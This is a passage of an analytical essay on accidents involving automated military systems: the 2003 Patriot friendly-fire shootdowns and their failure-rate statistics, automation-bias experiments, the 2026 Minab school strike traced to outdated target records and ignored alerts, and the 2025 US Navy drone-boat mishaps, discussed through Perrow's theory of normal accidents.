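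People also disagree about blame. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because in both shootdowns the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024) uses the Patriot shootdowns as one of four cases to argue that flawed software development and purchasing contribute to military accidents. Hawley likewise complains that most serious evaluation happens when a system is nearly complete, with little time or money left to redesign it. Soldiers may well have broken the rules too, but a design in which an order to prepare can launch a missile makes a small human mistake much more dangerous.

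### Two shootdowns among millions of encounters

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of the engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did too. None of the nine missiles caused any damage.

Over the same 30 days, however, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights near some 60 Patriot units. The Board estimated that Patriots might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even very unlikely failures could cause deaths.

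The Board did not publish an exact number of encounters. If each of the 60 units had observed each of the 41,000 flights once, there would have been 2.46 million encounters. The true number could be lower, because many flights were out of a given unit's range, or higher, because a radar can observe the same aircraft repeatedly. With 2.46 million independent encounters and a failure rate of one in a million, the expected number of shootdowns is about 2.5, and the chance of at least one is 91 per cent. To reduce that chance to 10 per cent, the failure rate would have to be about one in 23 million.

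The same two accidents give very different failure rates, depending on what counts as an occasion for failure.

| Occasion | Number | Friendly aircraft shot down |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement by a Patriot | 11 | 1 in 5.5 |
| Coalition flight | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Encounter between a unit and a flight (illustrative) | 2,460,000 | 1 in 1,230,000 |

Eighteen per cent of the Patriot's engagements hit its own side, but it left 99.995 per cent of friendly flights alone. The rate per flight is probably the most useful for pilots, and the rate per engagement for a commander deciding whether to trust the next alarm.

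Even the war was too short to measure the accident rate well. Two accidents in 41,000 flights are compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 5,700. That range also assumes constant conditions, but commanders changed the launch arrangements between the two accidents.

### Three million clean trials

Prewar tests could hardly have ruled out failures this rare. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the "rule of three".

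Let *p* be the chance of failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance that all *n* are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

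Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. If a test range flew 100 friendly aircraft past a battery every day, the trials would take 82 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million trials.

Live tests of the Patriot are on a completely different scale. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, lists four developmental Patriot flight test missions for the 2013 fiscal year. Four clean trials, taken alone, are compatible with a failure rate as high as 53 per cent. (The shortcut 3/*n* is too rough for so few trials, so this figure comes from the full equation.)

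Testers also use simulators, which can present a battery with many targets at once, including friendly aircraft. They can run millions of simulated encounters, but these include only the problems that somebody thought to program. A simulator that always models a working IFF, or a radar without interference, could complete three million runs without a failure and give no information about the failures of 2003. A million slight variations on one scenario also provide less evidence than a million independent trials would.

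### Why peacetime trials are not a fair sample of war

The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble the conditions of use. A Patriot crew on a test range would normally have its communications equipment, would probably face less interference from other radars, and knows that nobody is trying to kill it. The organisers also usually script the events in advance. Hawley reports that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in later tests of upgraded Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script.

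War also changes how often dangerous circumstances arise. Suppose a battery fires on a friendly aircraft only when the IFF fails while the crew is cut off from headquarters. If this happens in one encounter in 10,000 on a test range and one in 100 in war, the failure rate in war will be 100 times the rate measured in testing, even if the software and crew behave identically. These figures are invented, but nobody can know the real ones before the war starts.

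Another problem was that the Patriot had been designed for heavy missile attacks, in which quick and largely automatic firing makes sense. The Defense Science Board found that in Iraq, friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to 1. Crews that practise mainly against missiles get little experience of holding fire.

Peacetime experience did provide warnings, however. The Board noted that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. A member of the Army's investigating team told Hawley that his 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened to the Patriot in Iraq. But Hawley believes that specialists like him are very good at predicting which kinds of error will occur and very weak at predicting how many will occur and when. Knowing the kinds of error is enough to justify repairs and better training, but a long-term estimate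 also requires the number of errors.

### How readily people follow a machine

Automation bias can lead people to act on a wrong output, as the Patriot crews did, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for help after the shootdowns, described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." People are poor at staying alert through long quiet periods. Hawley concludes that an automated system is in practice fully automatic if its crew is inadequately trained.

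Accident reports cannot show how common automation bias is, because they cover only cases that went wrong. Horowitz and Kahn therefore ran an experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), with about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds for each picture. In most of these rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it was described as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its recommendation was correct.

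Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI and how much they had used it. The estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background, peaked at 25 per cent for people with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI, and that they learn its limits as they learn more.

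These percentages measure changed answers, which can include switches from a wrong answer to a right one. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5, so it was quite reasonable for them to take advice. The experiment is better evidence about who defers to AI than about how often deference does harm.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) counted errors directly. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9 per cent of the time, against 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. Those rounds include many in which the AI was right; when it was wrong, the estimated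 rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the comparison group.

The cadets were better at the task, with a practice score of 77 per cent against 52 per cent for the public. The difference in automation bias remained after statistical adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and AI background, so military education may partly explain it. But the surveys took place three years apart, the cadets were volunteers, and no lives depended on the answers. The experiment also did not test whether people overlook a threat when the machine raises no alarm.

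Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that aversion to algorithms was much more common than automation bias. That figure is probably too high, because the cadets' result seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right and so had no reason to change their answer. The result uses 516 rounds, close to the total of about 524 easier rounds in which cadets would have received AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9).

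Cadets followed advisers nearly twice as often when the description mentioned extensive testing, while it made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-judged trust. Trusting a tested system more is generally sensible, but in this experiment both kinds of adviser were equally likely to be wrong. The Army had taught Patriot crews to trust their software, so soldiers who pay close attention to a system's reputation might have been especially easy to mislead.

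Greater accuracy can also increase automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. In a hypothetical example, software makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases and its operators miss 10 per cent of them, so one error gets through. An upgrade reduces the errors to 2 in 1,000, but the operators now check less carefully and miss half, so one error still gets through. The failure rate of the software alone therefore can't serve as the failure rate of the weapon with its crew.

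Teaching crews to distrust automated systems is also dangerous. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output. After White's death, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively removed them from the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. The restriction did no harm in that war because no more missiles came, but it could have led to many deaths in another.

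### Kuwait, 2026: a human comparison

People also shoot down aircraft on their own side when no Patriot is involved. On the morning of 2 March 2026, Kuwait time, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. In *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), CENTCOM, the American military command for the Middle East, blamed Kuwaiti air defences, which were facing Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones at the time. Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

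Early suspicion fell on missiles fired from the ground. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* (Ryan) describes later reports, based on unnamed sources, that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles while responding to activity in the area. Officials had not confirmed this. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that the US Congressional Research Service now lists the three F-15Es as losses to friendly fire.

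Friendly fire is therefore well established, but the Kuwaiti pilot's role is not. No one has publicly explained what the pilot saw, whether the F-15Es' IFF was working, or who gave permission to fire. A modern fighter's radar and software help its pilot identify targets, so even a confirmed mistake by the pilot would not be purely human.

If the reports are right, one pilot shot down three friendly aircraft in a single incident, while the Patriots shot down two in the whole invasion of Iraq. The incident shows that human control does not prevent such accidents, but it doesn't show that people are less reliable than Patriots. A comparison would need the number of friendly aircraft that Kuwaiti pilots encountered and correctly left alone, which nobody has published. It would also depend on how harm is measured, because the Patriot shootdowns killed three people and the Kuwait incident killed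 none.

Another case followed on 4 December 2026, when a US F-16 pilot had to eject near the Strait of Hormuz. CENTCOM attributed the incident to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). An unnamed US official quoted in IBTimes UK's *Intercepts Show Iranians Confused Over Who Downed US F-16* (2026) said near misses were common in the strait because pilots have to fly close to the drones and missiles they are trying to stop. Near misses are much more frequent than shootdowns, so recording them carefully for both pilots and automated batteries would allow a fairer comparison of the two long before there were enough shootdowns to compare.

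## Interaction within one force: the strike on the school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. In the Patriot shootdowns, crews had about a minute to interpret what one weapon showed them, but the mistake at Minab built up over years and passed through several databases, a software platform and many people, all on the same side.

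More than 150 people died, most of them children, but the counts differ. Minab's general prosecutor gave the most detailed count, reported in DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026): 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child. Iranian state media gave a higher figure. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, mentioned 168 dead in OHCHR's *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk* (2026). The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* includes Bloomberg's count.

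| Origin of the figure | All deaths | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 |
| Bloomberg | more than 150 | at least 123 |
| UN human rights chief, March | 168 | no separate figure |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 |

State media reported the same number of dead children as Türk reported for all deaths, so one of the figures may be a garbled version of the other. The prosecutor's count is probably the best available because it specifies who died, but it comes from an official of a country at war.

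### What the evidence consists of

President Trump at first blamed Iran. Lowell reports in *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* that he relied on an early intelligence assessment that officials dismissed almost immediately. By 11 March, The New York Times (2026) had reported that a preliminary military investigation found the United States responsible. Officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM) had created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).

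A UN fact-finding mission also attributed the strike to the United States. One of its reasons, according to MyJoyOnline's *UN experts find ‘reasonable grounds’ to believe US strikes killed 177 civilians*, was that no other party to the war has Tomahawks. The mission also relied on media reports about the American inquiry, so its finding is only partly independent confirmation of those reports.

The Pentagon has not published the inquiry. Most of what is public about the decision comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg, CNN and the Los Angeles Times. Their accounts agree on the main points, but the reporters may have talked to some of the same people. The evidence from satellite images and the type of missile is much firmer than the evidence about what happened inside CENTCOM.

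### How the school stayed on the target list

The school's land had once been part of the base. Straight Arrow News describes satellite images from 2013 in which the two share a compound. By 2016 a fence separated them, and the school had its own entrance. The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg's account of the inquiry, reports that a playground and sports markings had also appeared years before the attack.

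American intelligence databases still listed the building as an IRGC facility. The main one, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates. The DIA is years behind schedule in replacing it with a more automated system called MARS. These details come from the Los Angeles Times investigation, which The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises. Outdated records were already a known problem. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or even 20 years old, and Congress's auditors criticised the system in 2020.

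In 2019 an analyst noticed that the Minab site had changed and wrote a note about it in an intelligence tool that was not connected to the official target database. The note never reached the commanders. Other people reviewed the building several times without correcting the record. A letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, published by Senator Tim Kaine's office, complains that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". These reviews added no new information, but each may have made the old entry look better supported.

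Old imagery does not fully explain the mistake. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The fence had been there since 2016. If both dates are right, the imagery showed the building fenced off from the base, though not necessarily that it was a school.

To guard against outdated records, the Pentagon's target-development platform displayed alerts on those that needed rechecking. In *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, Aydogan (2026) relays CNN's report that senior commanders set these alerts aside. Much of the intelligence behind the war's first targets was more than ten years old, because analysts had not managed to update everything in time. They had started with mobile and more threatening sites and left fixed ones for later. This order was sensible because a launcher can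 move from one day to the next, but the use of a fixed building can also change.

With so many old records, the alerts may also have been easy to ignore. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 600 of 1,000 targets carry an alert and 5 of those 600 are serious mistakes. A commander who ignores every alert will be right about 99 per cent of the time. Checking all 600 would find the mistakes but might delay the attack by weeks. A warning can therefore be correct and still give a hurried commander little help in finding the one target that is a school.

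### The Maven Smart System as a targeting platform

Maven began as image-recognition software, but by 2026 the Maven Smart System covered most of the steps between finding a target and attacking it. A Pentagon official quoted in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* said it replaces "eight or nine systems". Commanders can use it to identify a target on a screen, choose the forces to attack it and start the attack. The system also included Claude, a large language model made by the American company Anthropic. According to The Decoder, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war.

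No published account shows that the software chose the school on its own. "Suggested" could mean that a model found a target no one knew about, or only that it sorted and ranked a list that people had compiled earlier. Outsiders don't know whether Claude ever processed the Minab record, whether Maven moved it up the list, or what the reviewers saw on their screens.

Former military leaders interviewed for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* thought that the Minab complex would have been a "deliberate target", meaning one that planners select well in advance. It had probably been on a list the United States has built over decades. According to Semafor, AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. If so, the poor accuracy of Maven's recognition models in unfamiliar terrain may have had nothing to do with the strike, and Maven would have passed on an error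 that people had made long before.

Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that, according to the mission, the United States relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This does not fit very well with the published accounts of the Pentagon inquiry, which describe an old classification and do not mention a commander. Both could be true, but if someone received fresh intelligence about the compound shortly before the strike, the building was not just a forgotten entry on a long list, and there was a recent occasion to recheck it.

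### Speed, staff cuts and human approval

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By 11 March they had hit 5,500, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), an average of about 460 a day. The New Indian Express reports that diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the attack, which left only days to assess and approve the first 1,000 targets.

The number of reviewers is not public. If there were 20, each working 12 hours a day for three days without meal breaks, they would have 720 hours in total, or about 43 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. If every target needed four separate reviews, each review would get about 11 minutes.

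The Pentagon had also cut the staff whose job was to prevent civilian deaths. Straight Arrow News, citing ProPublica, reports that around 200 people once did this work and that the administration eliminated about 90 per cent of it. CENTCOM's team shrank from ten people to one, although officials later refilled a few positions to help with the Iran campaign. According to Bloomberg's sources, no one on the team reviewed the Minab site.

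A full team might have noticed the school, because its members ask who lives, works or studies near a target and would have had a reason to look at the playground. But ten people with 1,000 targets would have had 100 each, so they could easily have missed the school too.

The target passed through several layers of human approval, involving intelligence staff, imagery specialists, strike planners, lawyers and commanders. Bloomberg's sources said that confidence in the military classification stayed high throughout. American doctrine also has an optional step, target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is still unclear whether anyone at CENTCOM requested it for Minab.

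The missiles seem to have hit the building that planners had selected in the mistaken belief that it was military. The UN mission concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact", and survivors said that it was struck twice.

### Four checks and one wrong record

So many people approved the target that the failure looks extremely unlikely under the usual assumption that their checks were independent. If each of four independent checks misses one error in ten, one error in 10,000 gets past all four (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

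This calculation does not hold when there is a common-cause failure. Suppose all four reviewers use the same database to decide whether a building is military. If the database lists a school as a "naval facility", all four approve the target. Nearly every error of this type gets past them, however careful they are about everything else.

Real target lists contain both sorts of error. Let *s* be the share of errors that come from the common record, *m* the share of other errors that one check misses, and *k* the number of checks. If errors in the common record always pass, the share of all errors that gets through is

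*s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*^*k*

Adding checks makes *m*^*k* smaller but does nothing to *s*, so the result can never fall below *s*.

Now take a list of 1,000 targets with 20 mistakes in it, 5 of them due to outdated entries in the database.

| Checks | Mistakes that get through, of 20 |
|---|---|
| Four, if all errors were independent | 0.002 |
| Four that use the same database | about 5 |
| Five that use the same database | about 5 |
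| Four that use the same database, plus one that uses only new images and misses 4 in 10 | about 2 |

The fifth check in the last row is much worse than the others, which miss only 1 in 10 ordinary errors. It still prevents about three wrongful strikes, while a fifth check that is better but not independent of the others prevents almost none.

The high confidence at CENTCOM is understandable, because four approvals look like four separate pieces of evidence. But if all the reviewers consulted the same entry, their approvals are worth little more than one, since a single error in that entry could mislead them all.

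Minab fits this pattern only in part, however, because two safeguards did not depend on the database entry. One was the analyst's note of 2019, and the other was the alerts, since software can detect that an entry is old whether or not it is correct. Both worked up to a point but had no effect, because the note was in the wrong tool and commanders bypassed the alerts. Lack of time, a second common cause, shortened the reviews and gave commanders a reason to ignore the alerts, so the safeguards were weakest on the day the United States attacked the most targets.

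The case gives little basis for estimating a failure rate. One known error of this kind among about 1,000 targets is compatible with a true rate between 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 180. This range assumes that the targets were independent, but they shared a database and a deadline. There may also have been more than one error, since a strike on an empty warehouse because of an outdated record would kill no one and probably lead to no inquiry. A systematic check of the other first-day targets could show how many records were wrong, and would be far more informative than the single error that became public.

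### Human error, over-reliance and Palantir's denial

Semafor's sources blame people and old data. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting was a neglected profession that declined during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do it. By this account, the strike could have happened even if the people choosing targets had worked from paper files.

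Bloomberg's account of the inquiry gives AI a larger role. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials said that some CENTCOM staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. This would be a kind of automation bias that the aircraft-identification experiments did not test. The staff would have taken the lack of a warning as reassurance, though the software may never have checked for these problems.

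Palantir replies that it is not responsible for the data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the mistake. This can be true without contradicting Bloomberg's sources. A car without a blind-spot sensor is not defective, but a driver who thinks it has the sensor may still cause a crash. It therefore matters why the staff believed that Maven would check the data, and whether their training, their superiors or the company gave them that idea.

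Bloomberg's and CNN's accounts are harder to reconcile. It is odd that staff were waiting for Maven to flag old records if the target-development platform already displayed alerts about them. Perhaps junior staff trusted Maven while senior commanders dismissed the alerts, or the alerts appeared in a different program from the one most people used. To prevent a repeat, staff who never saw an alert would need better software or training, while commanders who saw one and carried on would need a rule that stops them.

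The strike might have happened without AI. The wrong entry was older than the Maven Smart System, and a slower campaign might have reached the same building a week later. But a slower campaign would also have left more time to find the mistake. If Maven made 1,000 targets in a day feasible, it contributed to the strike even if it handled the Minab record perfectly. However, people ordered the overwhelming first assault, and they might have rushed the reviews with any software. The published evidence seems to support old data and haste well as causes. Over-reliance on Maven is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from a few unnamed officials.

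Software of this type normally keeps logs, so the records that could settle this probably exist. They would show where the Minab target came from, which alerts appeared and who dismissed them. Democratic senators asked the Pentagon in April whether anyone had used AI to develop the target, but the public still has no official answer.

### Who is legally responsible

The laws of war forbid attacks on civilian buildings and require an attacker to take feasible steps to verify that a target is military. A commander who takes proper care and is still wrong has usually not committed a war crime. Legal responsibility therefore depends largely on what the people involved knew and could have checked.

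According to Amnesty International, if the attackers failed to identify the building as a school, that would indicate gross negligence and a serious violation of the laws of war. If they knew that a school stood next to the base and attacked without taking precautions such as striking at night, when it was empty, Amnesty says they would have recklessly launched an indiscriminate attack. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) also rejects a "blameless mistake", because using outdated intelligence shows that the attackers failed to take all feasible precautions.

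In September, the UN mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. In its view, US forces aimed at the school building while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian, "acting recklessly as regards the possibility that this would happen", which is more serious than negligence. The finding is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court requires for a conviction.

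American officials have responded that the United States does not target civilians, and Trump said in June that nobody had attacked the school on purpose. These statements do not really address the mission's finding about recklessness, because people can be reckless without intending harm.

If the cause was old data and human error, responsibility lies mainly with the commanders who approved the strike and the agencies that maintained the records. In that case, CNN's report about the alerts is the most damaging evidence, because a commander who dismisses a warning has some awareness of the risk. The defence could reply that an alert about an entry's age, repeated on very many targets, did not make the commander aware of a substantial risk at this building. A court would probably want to know how many alerts there were and how often earlier ones had turned out to matter.

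Over-reliance on AI makes individual guilt harder to prove. An officer who sincerely believed that Maven had checked the intelligence may not have been aware of the risk, and so would be difficult to call reckless. The responsibility of the United States as a state would be unchanged. This creates an unfortunate incentive, because the more a military trusts its software, the fewer people in it may know enough to be personally guilty. A prosecutor could still argue that it was reckless to assume the software had checked the intelligence without finding out whether it had. The argument would be stronger against those who organised the process than against a junior analyst with 11 minutes per target.

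If Palantir's position is correct, responsibility returns to the Pentagon. A supplier that never offered to verify intelligence has a good defense against the charge that it failed to do so. That defense would be weaker if the company's contract, training or sales material had led its customers to expect such checks.

### More AI checking

CENTCOM has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded the use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Palantir built tools for Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify the target. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send anything odd to a person.

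The new software can remove the dependence on one record only if it reads other sources. If it consults only the official database, it can find an old date or conflicting entries, but it cannot find a school that the database does not contain. Software that also searched the unconnected tools, new satellite images and public maps could have found the analyst's note, the fence or the playground. The public descriptions don't specify the software's sources, so it is unclear how independent the new checks are.

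In the earlier example, outdated entries caused five mistakes. An AI check that uses new images and misses 2 in 10 such mistakes would let one of the five through. If a person also examined new images independently and missed 4 in 10, the expected number would fall to 0.4. If the person stopped looking because the software was already checking, the number would return to one. That is still far fewer than five, so the AI check is worth having even if it makes people somewhat less careful.

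But it would also make every target depend on the same checking software. If that software cannot recognise, say, a clinic in a converted house, it will miss such clinics on every list. The problem is worse if the model that proposes targets also checks them, since it may repeat its own mistakes. An opponent could also exploit the public maps by labelling a barracks as a school.

CENTCOM could measure much of this by secretly adding test cases, such as real schools and clinics falsely recorded as military sites, to practice lists and counting how many the software and the staff catch, separately and together. Running the exercise twice, with three days and then three weeks for 1,000 targets, would show how much time pressure reduces the protection.

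If CNN's sources are right, commanders at Minab already had warnings and overrode them, so better detection would not have been enough to prevent the strike. More alerts could make overrides more likely. A more direct remedy would be to forbid striking any target with an unresolved alert unless a named officer gives written reasons, though this would slow strikes somewhat.

The military has also been slow to learn from the strike. Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike on school in Iran*, describes three standard stages of review after an attack. Analysts finished the first two within a week. In the third, the DIA normally examines all the relevant imagery and intelligence, but by early July nobody had ordered it. Cohen's sources said CENTCOM had given only a handful of officers access to the investigators' interviews, although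 commanders who were still launching strikes could have used the interviews to avoid similar mistakes. A US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage, and that the delay was due to failures that went back years and needed further examination.

The investigating officer submitted a first draft of the report in April. In October, officials told Bloomberg that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months and that the Pentagon intended to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. The Pentagon said in October that the investigation was still under way, in which case the 30 days had not begun.

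## Interaction of separately built machines: the US Navy's drone boat accidents, 2025

Between May and July 2025, US Navy trials of drone boats went wrong at least three times. A group of boats stopped dead, one boat capsized the vessel towing it, and another ran over a rival company's boat. The drone boats came from different companies, and one company's product could endanger another's, whereas at Minab the reviewers and their software relied on the same outdated record.

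Both accidents involved the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a 16-foot speedboat made by BlackSea Technologies of Baltimore. Its onboard systems run the engine and steering, while separate autonomy software sets its course. In June the Navy was testing two such programs, one from the defence contractor L3Harris and one from the newer firm Anduril, so even a single GARC combined BlackSea's work with another company's. The boats carried no live ammunition, so they were not autonomous weapons.

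### The towed boat

Katrina Manson's history of Project Maven gives the fullest account of the June accident, in a passage that Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) reproduces. Support vessels were towing several GARCs out of a marina near the Port Hueneme naval base in California. The drone boats' engines were in neutral, and their autonomy software was supposed to stay off until the boats were well out to sea.

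One GARC with L3Harris software was under tow when it lurched forward. Its autonomy mode, which required it to keep 80 metres away from all other objects, had come on. It sped off with the towline attached, then crossed back and forth in front of the towboat until the towboat capsized and threw its captain into the water. He had no way of taking control of the drone, which then turned and came towards him at speed. Another captain steered his boat between them, and a third boat picked up the man, who was not seriously injured. The incident lasted about three minutes.

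The 80-metre limit is a fixed rule, not one the software learned from data, and it is sensible on open water. But towlines for small boats are usually shorter than 80 metres, and the towboat would have followed the drone however hard it pulled, so the drone probably could not obey the rule. That might explain some of the erratic movement. Manson says it is still unclear why the drone turned back.

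A safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that switched off a safety lock meant to keep the drone from entering autonomy mode. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) quotes a slightly different explanation, "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", and says the drone hit the support boat. Both explanations could be true if the autonomy software started the engine once the lock was off. But switching off the lock would not by itself start the engine, and no public account explains what started it.

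After the accident, engineers added a physical button to the boats to block accidental commands of this kind, and made each boat display its mode prominently. The rival companies agreed to share safety lessons. L3Harris pointed out that the operator was not one of its employees.

### The collision

Reuters obtained video of the July accident and described it in a report that Dawn republished as *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025). One drone boat stalled during a test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second drone boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive identified the stalled boat, from its appearance, as a Corsair made by the Texas firm Saronic, and the other as a GARC. The GARC hit a wave just before the impact and seemed to continue on its course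 afterwards.

An unnamed person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the outside autonomy software. Reuters gave no technical details. As a hypothetical example, the onboard system could treat "neutral" as an order that lasts until a person cancels it, while the autonomy software treats it as a throttle setting it can change. Each program would pass its own company's tests, but the boat would still move when its crew expected it to stay put.

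After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had bought technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million, according to two unnamed people. The pause does not show that L3Harris was at fault, and the reports do not say whose autonomy software either boat was running in July. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product.

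The Navy does not seem to have published any finding on the collision, so it is unclear whether the moving GARC failed to detect the Corsair, detected it but could not turn in time, or was controlled by a person who was looking elsewhere.

### Perrow's two conditions

The American sociologist Charles Perrow offered a general explanation for accidents of this sort in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after studying the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. By "normal" he meant that some systems will occasionally have serious accidents because of how their parts fit together, even when designers and operators are competent. Such systems meet two conditions.

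Perrow was most worried about systems that combine complex interaction with tight coupling, such as nuclear plants. Interaction is complex when parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that one event leads to the next so fast, and with so little slack, that nobody can step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a timetabling mistake can wait a few days to be fixed. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple.

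The June accident fits his description well. A safety lock, a rule about distance and a towline were each there for a good reason, but together they caused a boat to capsize. The captain could not see which mode the drone was in. The two vessels were also tightly coupled, since a rope joined them and the captain had no control for stopping the drone.

Perrow also thought that investigators blame operators too readily. The dock operator did make a mistake, but one stray message should not be able to put a man in the water. The new button is a good repair because it adds slack, so a wrong message alone no longer has the same effect. It does little about other combinations nobody has thought of yet.

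The collision is harder to classify. The coupling was certainly tight, since a GARC covers 80 metres in about seven seconds at 22 knots, the speed for which BlackSea quotes the boat's range. But if the only fault was a broken sensor on the GARC, Perrow would have called the collision a component failure rather than a normal accident, because better parts can prevent it.

An earlier trial shows how much it matters to have time to respond to a failure. In May 2025, the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats that used Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. The Wall Street Journal, in a passage reproduced in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, reported that the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. Crews spent the night towing them ashore and finished at 9 a.m. The failure was confusing and a hazard to other vessels, but crews had hours to deal with it.

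Idling is usually safe for a single boat that receives an order it can't accept, but an idling boat is an obstacle to other boats nearby. The July collision happened after one boat had stopped and another had not, so a rule of stopping when in doubt protects a group only if the other boats detect that one has stopped.

Other researchers have disputed how inevitable such accidents are. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, where crews land jets on a crowded, moving deck with very few serious accidents. They credited constant training, overlapping checks and a culture in which junior sailors can halt an operation. Their findings are encouraging for the Navy, but carrier crews have had decades to learn what can go wrong on a flight deck, whereas drone companies sometimes change their software within days.

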